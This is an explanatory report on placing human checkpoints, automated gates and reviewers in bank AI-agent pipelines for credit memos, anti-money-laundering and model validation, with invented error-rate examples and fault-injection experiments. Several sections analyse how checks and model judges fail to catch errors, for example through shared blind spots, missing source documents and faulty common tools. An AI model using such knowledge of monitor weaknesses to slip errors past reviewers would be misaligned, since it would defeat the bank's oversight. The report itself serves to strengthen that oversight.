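# Where to Place Human Review When AI Agents Do Regulated Analysis in Banks

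## How agents do bank analysis, and where a person can step in

Banks employ many people to read documents and reach a reasoned conclusion about whether a company can repay a loan, whether a run of payments looks like money laundering, or whether a statistical model is fit for use. In 2025 and 2026, some banks began to give parts of that work to AI agents. An agent is a language model that has a goal and tools (a document store, a search function, a calculator) and chooses its own steps towards the goal. The Business Times' *How banks in Singapore put agentic AI to work* contrasts agents with earlier generative AI, which produces text or images in response to a prompt and typically leaves the next action to a person. An agent asked to find a company's total debt might open the annual report, follow a reference to a footnote, add up three figures there and return the total.

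Most bank analysis is too long a job for one agent, so builders divide it among several. In a pipeline, the output of one agent becomes the input of the next, in a chain or a branching graph. The point where one agent passes its output to another is called a handoff. Errors can pass through a handoff unnoticed because the receiving agent often works only from what it gets, without opening the original documents, and a wrong number looks just like a right one. People can step in at several points, and the bank's choice of point affects which errors they can find and who is accountable for the errors nobody finds.

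This analysis is regulated, meaning that the bank must be able to justify the result afterwards to a supervisor (the public authority that inspects it), a customer or a court. Ruta Merkeviciute, head of digital finance at the European Banking Authority, said in The Business Times' *Bank CEOs' AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs* (May 2026) that the aim is for human bankers always to be able to explain how the bank uses AI and how it reached an outcome. A bank that turned down a borrower for good reasons is therefore still in difficulty if it can no longer reconstruct them.

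### Three tasks

Credit assessment ends in a credit memo, which analyses a borrower and recommends whether to lend. To prepare one, bankers read market and industry reports, go through the company's accounts and meet the customer, according to The Business Times' *CEO Tan Su Shan on how agentic AI is transforming the bank*. Later readers may include the examiner, the other lender who took a share of the loan, and the workout officer, who salvages what they can after a default (The Legal 500, *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders*, 2026).

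Anti-money-laundering work starts from an alert. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that US bank examiners use, divides the process into five components: identifying unusual activity, managing alerts, deciding whether to file a suspicious activity report, completing and filing the report, and monitoring activity that continues. A US bank must file on transactions totalling $5,000 or more if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that they may involve laundering, were designed to evade the reporting rules, or have no apparent lawful purpose and no reasonable explanation given the facts. Much of the judgment is in the last test, where an investigator has to decide whether an innocent explanation is reasonable.

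A suspicious activity report goes to the authorities, but a decision not to file one may leave little or no record. The US Treasury's financial-crime unit has encouraged banks to document these decisions but has not required it, and a short statement is enough in most cases, according to *The Federal Financial Institution Regulators' New Guidance on Filing Suspicious Activity Reports* (2025). So if an agent wrongly closes an alert, a later reviewer may have very little to examine unless the bank keeps its own log of the agent's work.

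The third task is building and checking models, where "model" has a narrower meaning than in "language model". The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued in April 2026, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A typical example is a formula for the probability that a borrower will default. Developers choose the data, the assumptions and the method, and test the result. Validators examine whether the design is sound and compare the model's outputs with what actually happened. Their work generally begins before the bank first uses the model. The Federal Reserve says development and validation should be accompanied by "effective challenge", which is criticism from people who have the expertise to judge the model, enough independence to be objective,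 and the standing to get it changed.

Agents can write the code for such a formula, run the tests and draft the validation report. The guidance, which is not binding, excludes generative and agentic AI because the technology is novel and changing rapidly, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of US national banks. As worded, the guidance would cover a default formula built by agents but not the agents themselves.

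### A credit memo in four steps

Of the three tasks, credit is the easiest to follow step by step. In an invented example, a packaging manufacturer asks its bank for a five-year loan of $10 million, and the bank runs four agents on the request. The first extracts sales, profit, interest and borrowings from the company's annual accounts into a table. The second uses the table to compute ratios, including debt divided by EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, a rough measure of the cash the business earns each year). The third writes the risk narrative, which explains how the company could get into trouble and what would protect the bank if it did. The fourth checks the draft memo against the table and the bank's credit policy. A credit officer, an employee with authority to approve loans, then reads the memo and decides.

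This is a simplified version of a design in McKinsey's *The future is agentic*, an article on corporate lending. In McKinsey's design, one layer of agents takes in reports, calculates the metrics and drafts narratives. A second layer checks each step for completeness, consistency and compliance with policy, and a third compiles the findings. Credit officers then validate and finalise the result.

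Suppose the first agent makes one mistake. The accounts show $14 million of bank borrowings and, under "other liabilities", another $12 million that a note identifies as an interest-bearing loan from a company with the same owner. The agent records only the $14 million. With the new loan added, the table shows debt of $24 million instead of $36 million. EBITDA is $8 million, so the second agent reports a ratio of 3.0. The true ratio is 4.5, which is above the bank's limit of 4.0. The third agent writes that the company's borrowing is moderate. The fourth finds that the narrative matches the ratio and the ratio matches the table, and passes the memo on. The last three agents worked correctly from what they received, but the credit officer gets a consistent memo recommending a loan that the bank's policy forbids.

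A slip of this kind is plausible. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, describes a medium-sized commercial bank that uses generative AI to prepare small-business credit proposals. The system extracted financial data with "over 80% accuracy". The case study does not define accuracy, but at face value the figure means that nearly a fifth of the extracted data could be wrong.

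### Five places for a person

A person can first step in before the pipeline starts, by setting its limits. That person decides which borrowers the agents may handle, which databases they may open, what counts as debt, and which conditions trigger escalation to a person. The Financial Stability Board cites limits like these as a control on agents, and uses "human-in-command" for the high-level decision about how much autonomy a system gets. A rule that loans from related companies count as debt might have prevented the $12 million error in this memo and the same mistake in every later one, but someone would have had to foresee the problem to write the rule.

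Approval at a handoff deals with the particular case. The pipeline stops after the extraction, an analyst compares the table with the accounts, and the second agent starts only when the analyst has approved or corrected the figures. This is about the best position a reviewer can be in, because an extraction error appears as a difference between the two documents. Merkeviciute wants this kind of review, and told The Business Times that people should check AI credit assessments at numerous points along the chain, not only at the end. The analyst's check of the figures cannot catch later errors. For example, the analyst would miss a claim by the third agent that the manufacturer has a secure contract with its main customer, when the contract runs out in the spring, because the check takes place before the third agent writes anything.

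Final sign-off checks only the finished output. The credit officer sees the whole argument, so she can notice, as no earlier reviewer can, that the memo dwells on the wrong risks or contradicts what she heard when she visited the factory. But she would struggle to notice the missing $12 million, because the memo is internally consistent. To find the error, she would have to open the accounts herself and redo the first agent's work.

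The bank may not pay out a loan until weeks after the memo is approved, so a person can make a separate check just before payment. They can confirm that the owner has signed the guarantee, that the company's position hasn't changed, and that the amount is what the credit officer approved. After payment, the bank can only try to get its money back. For agents that execute transactions, the Financial Stability Board suggests human approval or dual authorisation above a certain value. This is similar to maker-checker, the bank control under which whoever prepares a transaction or document may not approve it. The step equivalent to payment is filing the report in money-laundering work, and starting to use the new model for real decisions in modelling. A guide that the OCC gave its examiners in November 2026 also covers how far an action can be undone. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory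 Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) gives the guide's example that a simple agent with authority to start transactions may carry more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts.

Finally, a person can review the agent's work after the fact. A reviewer takes, say, twenty of last quarter's four hundred memos and repeats the extraction from the accounts. This is too late for the packaging loan, but it can reveal repeated errors. If the agent missed a related-company loan in three of the twenty, the bank has a reason to rewrite the limits and reopen the other memos. Sampling can also check the reviewers. The Financial Stability Board suggests investigating cases in which people consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changes.

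A human checkpoint is a point where the pipeline stops until a person approves, edits or rejects the work. Checkpoints occur at handoffs, at final sign-off and before irreversible actions. "Human-in-the-loop" normally refers to this arrangement. With a human-on-the-loop, a person monitors the running system and can intervene, but the system does not wait for approval. For example, a manager might watch forty memos in progress and be able to halt any of them, but all forty continue if she steps away.

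The Financial Stability Board stretches "human-on-the-loop" beyond its strict sense to cover systems that call in a person only when necessary, such as a chatbot that alerts staff when a customer seems frustrated. If an escalated case then waits for an answer, it has reached a checkpoint, even though most cases never do. Readers therefore can't tell from the label alone whether any case stops for a person. Alain Otaegui, a policy expert at the European Banking Authority, told The Business Times that banks should keep "at least some minimum level of human on the loop" in compliance tasks such as identity checks. A bank could satisfy the strict sense of that phrase without anyone looking at an individual check.

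The fourth agent in the example is an automated gate, which is a check by software or another model with no person involved. A gate can be much simpler than an agent. A few lines of code can reject any table in which assets do not equal liabilities plus equity. McKinsey recommends "critic" agents that monitor data quality and outputs, and "control" agents that compare the work with the bank's policies. Gates can run on every case and take little staff time. The gate in the example failed because it compared the memo with a table that was already wrong. Giving it the accounts as well might have fixed that, but the bank still could not hold the gate accountable for the loan.

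### Finding errors and fixing responsibility

Banks put people into the process to find errors and to assign responsibility to an identifiable person who made the decision and can explain it. A single review may serve both purposes or only one, as the packaging loan shows.

The analyst at the first handoff is the person most likely to find the $12 million, but she approves only a table. If the manufacturer fails two years later because its main customer left, nobody will ask her why the bank lent. The credit officer decided to lend and her name is on the file, but the error is nearly invisible to her at that stage. Whoever set the limits answers for letting the pipeline handle loans like this one, but not for this particular loan. A reviewer who samples old memos makes no lending decisions, but may learn more about the agents' mistakes than anyone else in the bank.

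Another reason for human review, whatever the error rate, is to make someone responsible for the decision. The FFIEC manual says banks' procedures should name the person or department responsible for each of the five components of suspicious-activity work, including the decision whether to file. In lending, The Legal 500 article argues that a credit file is there to prove that someone who understood the borrower made the decision, and that AI can organise the file but cannot supply that proof. Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, criticises routine human approval in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, arguing that banks need evidence of where intervention catches material problems and where it merely adds delay. But he accepts that a checkpoint may remain necessary for audit or accountability even when the reviewer rarely changes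 anything.

The credit officer's signature is not enough if she had neither the time nor the documents to test the memo. It would show a court or an examiner whom to blame, but little about why the bank lent. People tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which is known as automation bias. According to PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026), the OCC's guide warns that a person who just clicks "approve" does not count as real oversight.

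She could approve every handoff as well, which may be sensible for one loan of $10 million but becomes expensive across thousands of cases. Pan cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75 per cent of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent, against 20 to 25 per cent for the use of the language model. The shares will differ in corporate credit, but banks will face pressure in both businesses to choose a few checkpoints and leave the rest of the pipeline to gates and samples.

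### How far banks have gone

The nearest real counterpart to the example is at DBS, Singapore's largest bank. A May 2026 Business Times interview with its chief executive, Tan Su Shan, describes a system of up to 70 agents that drafts a credit memo, which the credit manager reviews before making the final call. finews.asia's *DBS Rolls Out Agentic AI to 1'500 Bankers* reports that the system handles more than 70 separate tasks. In August, after a pilot with 150 employees, DBS began extending it to about 1,500 relationship managers and credit risk managers. According to DBS, memos and related credit work can take up to 40 per cent of a relationship manager's time, and the bank aims to cut that time by at least 30 per cent. The Asian Banker's *DBS deploys agentic AI in corporate credit* notes that DBS does not describe the agents as making the credit decision. Bankers can also work with the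 agents to research further and refine the draft, but neither the interview nor the finews.asia report mentions a stop for approval between one agent and the next.

At Deutsche Bank, agents help draft analyses for credit officers. The bank's chief risk officer, Marcus Chromik, told McKinsey that it was "early days", though he already saw significant benefits. McKinsey also describes an unnamed institution that halved the time its staff need for a financial-risk analysis. A credit officer there still reviews and edits each draft. McKinsey, which advises banks on such projects, does not report how many errors the officers found.

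In a fraud-detection case from the Financial Stability Board, the person steps in at a different point. A large international bank runs an agent that looks for new fraud patterns and proposes rules for detecting them, and the bank's fraud analysts approve every new rule before it takes effect. The agent has helped write or revise about three in four of the bank's card-fraud rules. The analysts' approval comes just before the consequential step and covers the whole rule, so one analyst's decision governs a very large number of payments that no analyst will look at.

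These banks are ahead of most. An EY survey for 2025 found that 52 per cent of banks had piloted agentic AI and 16 per cent had fully deployed it, according to the Greek outlet Newsbeast's *Τράπεζες και Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* ("Banks and Artificial Intelligence"). Bhavi Mehta, a partner at the consultancy Bain, told The Business Times in May 2026 that the technology was still experimental at most financial firms, which had rolled it out "in very narrow areas".

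There is even less public evidence on investigations. The Financial Stability Board says that some medium to large institutions save significant time by using generative AI to correlate information and write the narratives in money-laundering cases, but it gives no error rates. Gabani (2026) surveyed the published work for *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* and found 18 relevant sources on fraud and investigation. Most of the evidence on agents that investigate comes from three systems, and the sources contain little about banks' own fraud work, partly because publishing the details could help criminals. None of the 18 sources reports the dollar cost of a single decision.

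## Calculating what a checkpoint catches and what it costs

Before a bank pays for a checkpoint, it can estimate how many errors a reviewer there would catch from how many each agent makes and what share the reviewer would notice at that point. To decide whether the checkpoint is worth paying for, it also needs the cost of checking the work and the cost of correcting errors late. The public accounts of the banks' pipelines omit these figures, so the example below uses invented ones.

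### One thousand memos

Suppose a pipeline writes 1,000 credit memos that contain 90 errors: 40 in extraction, 20 in calculation and 30 in the narrative. An analyst who compares each extracted table with the accounts catches 80 per cent of the extraction errors, which is 32. The 50 calculation and narrative errors don't exist yet. A credit officer at final sign-off could find all three kinds, but the extraction errors are the hardest for her to see. She catches 50 per cent of those, 60 per cent of the calculation errors and 80 per cent of the narrative errors, or 56 in total. If the bank uses both people, the analyst removes 32 extraction errors and the officer finds half of the 8 that remain.

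| Kind of error | In 1,000 memos | Analyst alone | Officer alone | Both | Left after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 40 | 32 | 20 | 36 | 4 |
| Calculation | 20 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| Narrative | 30 | 0 | 24 | 24 | 6 |
| Total | 90 | 32 | 56 | 72 | 18 |

If the bank can afford only one of them, it should choose the officer. But the ranking depends on where the errors arise and how quickly they become harder to see. With 70 extraction errors and 10 of each other kind, the analyst would catch 56 and the officer 49. If the officer caught only 20 per cent of those extraction errors, her total would fall to 28.

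Measurements from one pipeline may not carry over to another. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested four language models on document tasks like those that regulated financial firms do every day. The models extracted fixed fields from fund documents without error, but were right only 80 per cent of the time when checking whether a closing balance agreed with an opening balance and a list of transactions. The documents for both tasks were synthetic and cleaner than real ones. On these results, a bank would worry about calculation errors first, and a few lines of code that recompute every ratio might catch many of them. The small-business lender in the Financial Stability Board's case study, whose system extracted data with "over 80% accuracy", has more reason to worry about extraction.

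Once a bank knows where its errors arise, it can put its checks there. *Sherlock* (2025) places automated gates according to the errors observed at each step. It reached higher accuracy on a smaller budget than placing gates randomly or at even intervals.

Late corrections take longer because the later agents have already used the wrong figure. Suppose an extraction error takes 10 minutes to correct at the handoff and three hours at final sign-off, when the agents have to recompute the ratios and rewrite the narrative, and the officer has to reread the memo. Adding the analyst's check to the officer's review reduces late corrections from 20 to 4, which saves 48 hours. The 32 early corrections take about 5 hours, and the analyst's checks take 250 hours if she spends 15 minutes on each table. The bank therefore spends a net 207 hours to catch 16 more errors, or about 13 hours per error. That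 is worthwhile for a missing $12 million loan but not for a misspelt address.

A bank can also decide which checkpoints to add first by how much work a late reversal would undo. *pAI-Econ-claude* (2026), a multi-agent system for developing economic theory, places its human checkpoints on this principle. A person reviews the choice of equilibrium concept early because a wrong choice invalidates every later proof, whereas the researcher can tone down an overstated interpretation at any time. The definition of debt in a credit memo is like the equilibrium concept, since a wrong definition invalidates the later calculations that use it.

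Counting errors treats them all as equally serious. *Queue & AI* (2026), a model of how AI changes the flow of work through an organisation, similarly assumes that review lowers the chance that an error escapes but doesn't affect how serious an escaped error is. The paper leaves open whether real review also removes the worst errors. For a lender, this may matter more than the total number of errors, since one of the 18 remaining could cost more than the other 17 combined.

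The best place for review can also change over time. In *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems*, Heydari (2026) simulated a workflow that succeeds only if every stage is correct and has too few reviewers to cover every stage. Review improved both the reviewers' skills and the AI's, which changed where the next review was most useful. A simple priority rule that responded to these changes did better than the best fixed schedule. A bank could apply this by recounting its errors every quarter and moving its reviewers accordingly.

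### When two reviewers miss the same errors

The total of 72 depends on the officer finding half of the extraction errors the analyst missed. But the analyst may have missed them because they were hard to find. If the officer also misses all 8, the two together catch 68 errors and miss 22.

The same problem arises whenever a bank adds a second reviewer. Suppose two reviewers each miss 30 per cent of errors. If their misses are independent, both will miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent, of errors. If the second follows the first, both will miss close to 30 per cent, and the second review adds almost nothing. In general, the share that both miss is m² + r × m(1 − m), where m is each reviewer's miss rate and r is the correlation between their misses. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss 19.5 per cent of errors, more than twice the share for independent reviewers.

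In the packaging loan, a second credit officer who read the same memo would overlook the missing $12 million for the same reason as the first. A bank will therefore often gain more by giving the second reviewer different documents, such as the company's accounts, and hiding the first reviewer's verdict than by adding another signature.

Automated gates can share blind spots too. *pAI-Econ-claude* acknowledges that its gates, which are all language models, are exposed to the failures they are meant to detect.

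### When errors are rare

Even a good reviewer can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 items are wrong, and that a reviewer has a hit rate of 80 per cent and a false alarm rate of 10 per cent. The reviewer flags 16 of the 20 wrong items and 98 of the 980 correct ones, so only 16 of the 114 flags, or about 14 per cent, are real errors.

The check may still be useful. If a gate does the flagging and people investigate only the flagged items, they review 114 items instead of 1,000. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026), which describes a multi-agent design where a screening step decides what needs a full review, states that screening saves money if it costs less than the full reviews it avoids. Here the gate avoids 88.6 per cent of full reviews, so it saves money if screening each item costs less than 88.6 per cent of a full review. This calculation leaves out the cost of the 4 wrong items that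 the gate passes and nobody reviews.

This calculation needs the real error rate, and *Jev-LiteMAS* warns against taking it from tests in which researchers plant errors. If half of the items in a test are wrong, the same check flags 400 wrong items and 50 correct ones, so 89 per cent of its flags are real. That share will be lower in a bank's ordinary work if errors are rarer there. Planted errors can show how often a check catches an error, but a bank has to count the errors in its own ordinary work to find its error rate.

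When errors are rare enough, checking everything takes more time than it saves. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gave AI reviewers a task in which a full check took 27 minutes, at 3 minutes per lookup, and an escaped error lost 10 hours. A full check therefore saves time on average if more than 27/600, or 4.5 per cent, of drafts are wrong. When told the true error rate, the reviewers almost always checked either nothing or everything, although partial checks would have had some value. They switched from checking nothing to checking everything near the break-even rate.

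In the same experiment, the reviewers corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews in which they looked up a line that exposed it, so they missed it only when they didn't look up such a line. A check's hit rate can therefore fall when errors become rarer, even if the reviewer's ability stays the same. The reviewers were language models, and people may react differently to rare errors.

### Sensitivity and threshold

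Signal detection theory separates two ways a reviewer can catch more errors: getting better at telling wrong items from right ones, and flagging items on weaker evidence. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who oversee AI. They call the ability to detect errors "sensitivity" and the tendency to report an error, given some evidence of one, "response bias". Response bias works like a threshold. A cautious reviewer flags a loan memo at the first oddity, while a busy one flags only glaring problems.

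*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) gives the standard formulas. Sensitivity is d′ = Z(H) − Z(F), where H is the hit rate, F is the false alarm rate and Z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve. The threshold is c = −½[Z(H) + Z(F)], and a higher c means the reviewer wants more evidence before flagging an item. With a hit rate of 80 per cent and a false alarm rate of 10 per cent, d′ is 2.12 and c is 0.22. The simplest version of the theory assumes that the evidence from right items and the evidence from wrong items follow bell curves of equal width. On that assumption, we can hold sensitivity at 2.12, move the threshold and calculate what happens to the same 1,000 items.

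| Threshold | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Errors caught, of 20 | False flags | Flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 32% | 19 | 310 | 6% |
| Middle | 80% | 10% | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| High | 53% | 2% | 11 | 20 | 35% |

These reviewers are equally skilled. The best threshold depends on what a missed error costs compared with a false alarm. A bank might use the low threshold for $10 million loans and the high one for small overdrafts.

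Plain accuracy is a poor way to compare reviewers. Someone who approves all 1,000 items without reading them is right 98 per cent of the time, because 980 are correct, but catches none of the 20 errors. The reviewer with the middle threshold catches 16 of them, yet she is right only 90 per cent of the time.

Placement matters mostly because it affects the reviewer's sensitivity. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight that also treats monitoring as signal detection, lists the overseer's ability to detect the relevant cues as one condition for success. The analyst at the handoff can detect them because she has the accounts next to the table. If the bank merely tells the credit officer to be stricter with finished memos, it lowers her threshold for sending them back. She will return more sound memos along with the faulty ones, and will still have no particular reason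 to suspect the packaging loan.

A threshold can also shift unintentionally. Benk and Miller asked 290 people to judge whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. People who received recommendations from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time accepted weaker evidence that the theme was present than people who had no AI, although the groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or sensitivity. Greater knowledge of the task improved sensitivity but did not prevent the shift. Judging sets of words is very different from reviewing credit memos, but a bank that tracks only its reviewers' accuracy could miss a similar shift.

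### How often to stop the chain

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many language model calls it takes to get a chain of dependent steps right, and measures each check in the same unit. An error that no check detects stays in the chain to the end.

Without a check, a builder can run each step several times and keep the most common answer. For the hardest chains, in which later steps don't reveal an earlier error, this takes at least n/(4γ²) × log(n/8δ) calls on average. Here n is the number of steps, δ is the acceptable chance that the whole chain fails, and γ is the gap between the probability of the right answer and that of the likeliest wrong one. If a chain has 20 steps, the acceptable failure rate is 10 per cent, and the agent gives the right answer 60 per cent of the time and the same wrong answer the other 40 per cent, the minimum is about 400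 calls. With a perfect check after every step, the agent can repeat each step until the check accepts it. Counting each check as one call, this takes about 67 calls on average.

Repetition takes many runs because it adds no information about which answer is correct. It also works only if the right answer is the most likely one at every step. An agent that regularly leaves out related-company loans will keep reporting $24 million of debt, so a vote among its answers will select the wrong figure.

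Real checks make mistakes. In Zhao and colleagues' model, each check that an answer passes multiplies the odds that it is wrong by the chance of accepting a wrong answer, divided by the chance of accepting a right one. A check that misses 30 per cent of errors and rejects 10 per cent of correct answers therefore divides those odds by three. If 5 per cent of answers are wrong at the start, about 1.7 per cent of those accepted after one check are wrong, and 0.6 per cent after two. But the formula assumes that the checks err independently, which was not true of two officers reading the same memo.

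The remaining choice is how many steps to allow between checks. If a check fails, the agent must redo every step since the previous check. When errors are rare and each check has a fixed cost c, the cheapest interval is roughly the square root of c/ε, where ε is the error rate per step. Zhao and colleagues tested the exact version of this rule on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, using 16-step arithmetic problems with an error rate of about 5 per cent per step. Of the intervals they tried, the cheapest was 4 steps when a check cost as much as one model call, 8 steps when it cost as much as 4 calls, and all 16 steps when it cost as much as 16 calls.

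The rule assumes a perfect check that costs the same however much work it covers. Under those assumptions, the expense of human review seems to favor final sign-off alone. If the cost instead rises in proportion to the number of steps covered, it is cheapest to check every step. Human review falls somewhere in between. A credit officer has to learn about the borrower once, whatever the length of the memo, but comparing figures with the accounts takes longer when there are more of them. People are also far from perfect at spotting old errors in finished work, which is another reason to stop for review earlier than the rule suggests.

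### A cheap gate or an independent reviewer

A gate may rely on the same faulty tool as the agents it checks. For example, if the software that reads the annual accounts drops footnotes, a gate that uses it will also miss the $12 million loan. An independent person costs more but can still find it. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (Anand and Singh, 2026) calculates when to pay for the independent check.

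In the model, each step turns a correct item into a wrong one with probability g, and a check catches a share ρ of the errors that arrive from the previous step. If m is the share of items that arrive wrong, the share that leave wrong is g + (1 − g)(1 − ρ)m. With g at 10 per cent and no checks, 41 per cent of items are wrong after five steps and 93 per cent after 25. With a check at every step that catches 60 per cent of inherited errors, the share levels off at about 16 per cent. Even a perfect check at every step would leave 10 per cent wrong, because it examines only what the step received, not the errors the step adds. A pipeline with a check at every handoff would therefore still need one after its last agent.

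The choice of check depends on how likely it is that the shared tool is faulty. In an invented case, the gate catches 80 per cent of inherited errors when its tool works and 20 per cent when it doesn't. A person catches 90 per cent either way but costs $20 more per memo. One memo in ten arrives wrong, and an escaped error costs $1,000. Leaving aside new errors, and before the extra $20, the person prevents $10 more in losses per memo than the gate if the tool works and $70 more if it doesn't. The bank should switch from the gate to the person once the probability of a fault exceeds one in six.

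To estimate that probability, the bank needs a warning sign, such as a rise in mismatches between the agent's figures and a second data source. In one of Anand and Singh's simulations, a policy that switched in response to such a warning sign left 13.7 per cent of items wrong, compared with 18.3 per cent for the best fixed mixture of checks at the same cost. Switching brought no gain when the warning sign carried no information.

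These results depend on the strong assumptions that every item is entirely right or entirely wrong, that failures are independent once the state of the tool is known, and that checking affects neither later errors nor later warning signs. Anand and Singh tested the policy in simulations built on the same assumptions, with no bank data. The threshold of one in six illustrates the trade-off, but a bank could not use it without measuring its own error rates and costs.

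### What a human check costs

McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) shows the cost of review most clearly. It is the source of Pan's figure that human oversight makes up 70 to 75 per cent of the variable costs of a bank's customer-service agent. Variable costs rise with each case. They exclude the cloud infrastructure and the staff who maintain the agent, so oversight is a smaller share of the total cost.

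McKinsey also expects risk and other specialists to review 10 to 20 per cent of an agent's runs in customer onboarding. Its figure of 72 per cent for reviewers' share of variable costs is for a different kind of work, but together the two figures suggest how expensive full review could be. If reviewers looked at 15 per cent of runs and accounted for 72 per cent of variable costs, reviewing every run would multiply total variable costs by about five. This rough calculation assumes that the extra reviews would cost as much as the present ones, but they may cost less, because the runs that people review now are probably the difficult ones.

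A bank can reduce that cost if the agents indicate which parts of their work are doubtful. When the tools in Ahuja's tests gave no confidence level, a reviewer had to check all of the output. When they had to cite a source and state their confidence for each item, the reviewer could skip about half, and the errors left in the output stayed within a limit of 1 per cent in 17 of 20 configurations. Having the tool check its own work in a second pass reduced the share to review to 44 per cent, but the errors stayed within the limit in only 16 configurations. For summaries of long documents, stated confidence was almost useless as a guide to which claims were right. This is a problem for credit memos, because the risk narrative is closer to a summary than to a table of figures.

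A bank might also get more from spending on a better first draft than on another check. *Counting the Bandages* compared a cheaper model whose drafts were reviewed with a stronger model working alone. Neither approach let any errors through, but the reviewed drafts cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long. The comparison covered only 20 sets of documents, and the reviewer was another model rather than a banker.

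## Experiments that plant errors in agent pipelines

The previous section used invented hit rates. Researchers can measure real ones by planting errors in a pipeline, a method engineers call fault injection. They change a figure, a message or an instruction, let the agents carry on, and trace the effect to the final output. Because they know what the error is and where it started, they can tell for certain whether a check caught it, which a bank can rarely do by rereading its own memos.

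The experiments test automated gates and other agents, not people. They can show whether an error is still visible at some point in the chain, but not how often a credit officer with thirty memos to read would notice it.

### From a false figure to an approved sentence

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, built a chain of four agents much like the one in the packaging loan. An extraction agent takes exact figures from US company filings, a calculating agent works out changes and ratios, a writing agent turns them into a narrative of 300 to 500 words, and a reviewing agent checks the text for consistency. Only the extraction agent has the filings, and each later agent works from the previous agent's text.

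They illustrate the problem with Boeing's cost of goods sold, which was $63.1 billion. Suppose the extraction agent reports $71.2 billion. The calculating agent then works out that costs rose by 8.3 per cent, and the writing agent reports "significant cost headwinds" and attributes them to supply-chain disruptions. The reviewing agent, which has no filing to check the text against, approves a "well-structured analysis with sound reasoning". Anyone with the filing could have caught the original error by comparing two numbers, but checking the 8.3 per cent also requires the previous year's costs and a calculation. The supply-chain explanation then gives readers a reason to believe the false figure.

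To measure this, Singh and Pawar took 140 questions from FinanceBench, a set of questions and expert answers about company filings. They planted 346 errors in the extraction agent's output, two or three per question, using a program that moved dollar amounts and other large numbers up or down by 15 to 40 per cent, and percentages by 3 to 12 points. Two checks then examined each agent's output. A model judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, looked for suspicious claims without access to the filings. A number matcher, a simple program, compared the figures with the right answers.

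| Text examined after | Model judge | Number matcher | Found by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Calculation | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writing | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Review | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

For both checks, detection fell most when raw figures were converted into ratios. The reviewing agent had little effect on detection because it edited the text without transforming it. In the final text, 82 of the 346 errors escaped both checks.

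Part of this decline may be misleading, because Singh and Pawar count any error that neither check finds as having survived, when some of those figures may have dropped out. When they later ran the chain without checks, nearly two-fifths of the planted figures had disappeared by the final report, most of them when the writing agent condensed the analysis. They also give no false alarm rate for the judge, so its 72 per cent could reflect either skill or a low threshold for flagging.

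A stronger judge catches more errors but still misses some. Singh and Pawar gave the extraction agent's output to four other models, which found between 51.4 and 87.0 per cent of the errors. The models did well on false percentages, which often looked absurd, and worse on false dollar amounts, of which even the best model missed about one in seven. Newer models may judge plausibility better, but $71.2 billion is a believable cost for a company of Boeing's size, and a judge would need the filing to know whether the figure should be $63.1 billion instead.

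### Gates at every handoff

In their main experiment, Singh and Pawar ran the chain on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in three ways: with no check, with a number matcher after the last agent, and with the same matcher at each of the three handoffs. When the matcher found a wrong figure at a handoff, it attached a correction for the next agent to use.

| | No check | End check | Gate at every handoff |
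|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors still in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports with no planted error left | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score, out of 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The paper concludes that when verification happens matters more than whether it happens. The experiment can't support so strong a claim, because its comparison mixes the timing of a check with the power to change the text. The end check could detect errors but could not lower their survival, since no agent came after it to receive a correction. The 2.3-point difference between the end check and no check is presumably ordinary variation between runs.

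A credit officer at final sign-off, however, can send a memo back for correction. The first experiment allows a rough estimate of how much this would help. The matcher found 67.1 per cent of the planted errors in the final text, so correcting all of those would have left at most a third. Gates at the handoffs would probably still have done better, but by much less than 42 points. The estimate is loose because the two experiments used different models and slightly different matchers, and no credit officer has a list of right answers.

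Singh and Pawar also argue that nearly 90 per cent of errors are beyond recovery once they are in a narrative, because the gate after the writing agent flagged only 10.7 per cent of the 346 errors, compared with 75.4 per cent at the gate after extraction and 51.7 per cent at the gate after calculation. But only 24.6 per cent of the planted figures were still in the text after the writing stage, partly because of the earlier gates. The last gate therefore flagged about 37 of the roughly 85 errors left, or more than four in ten.

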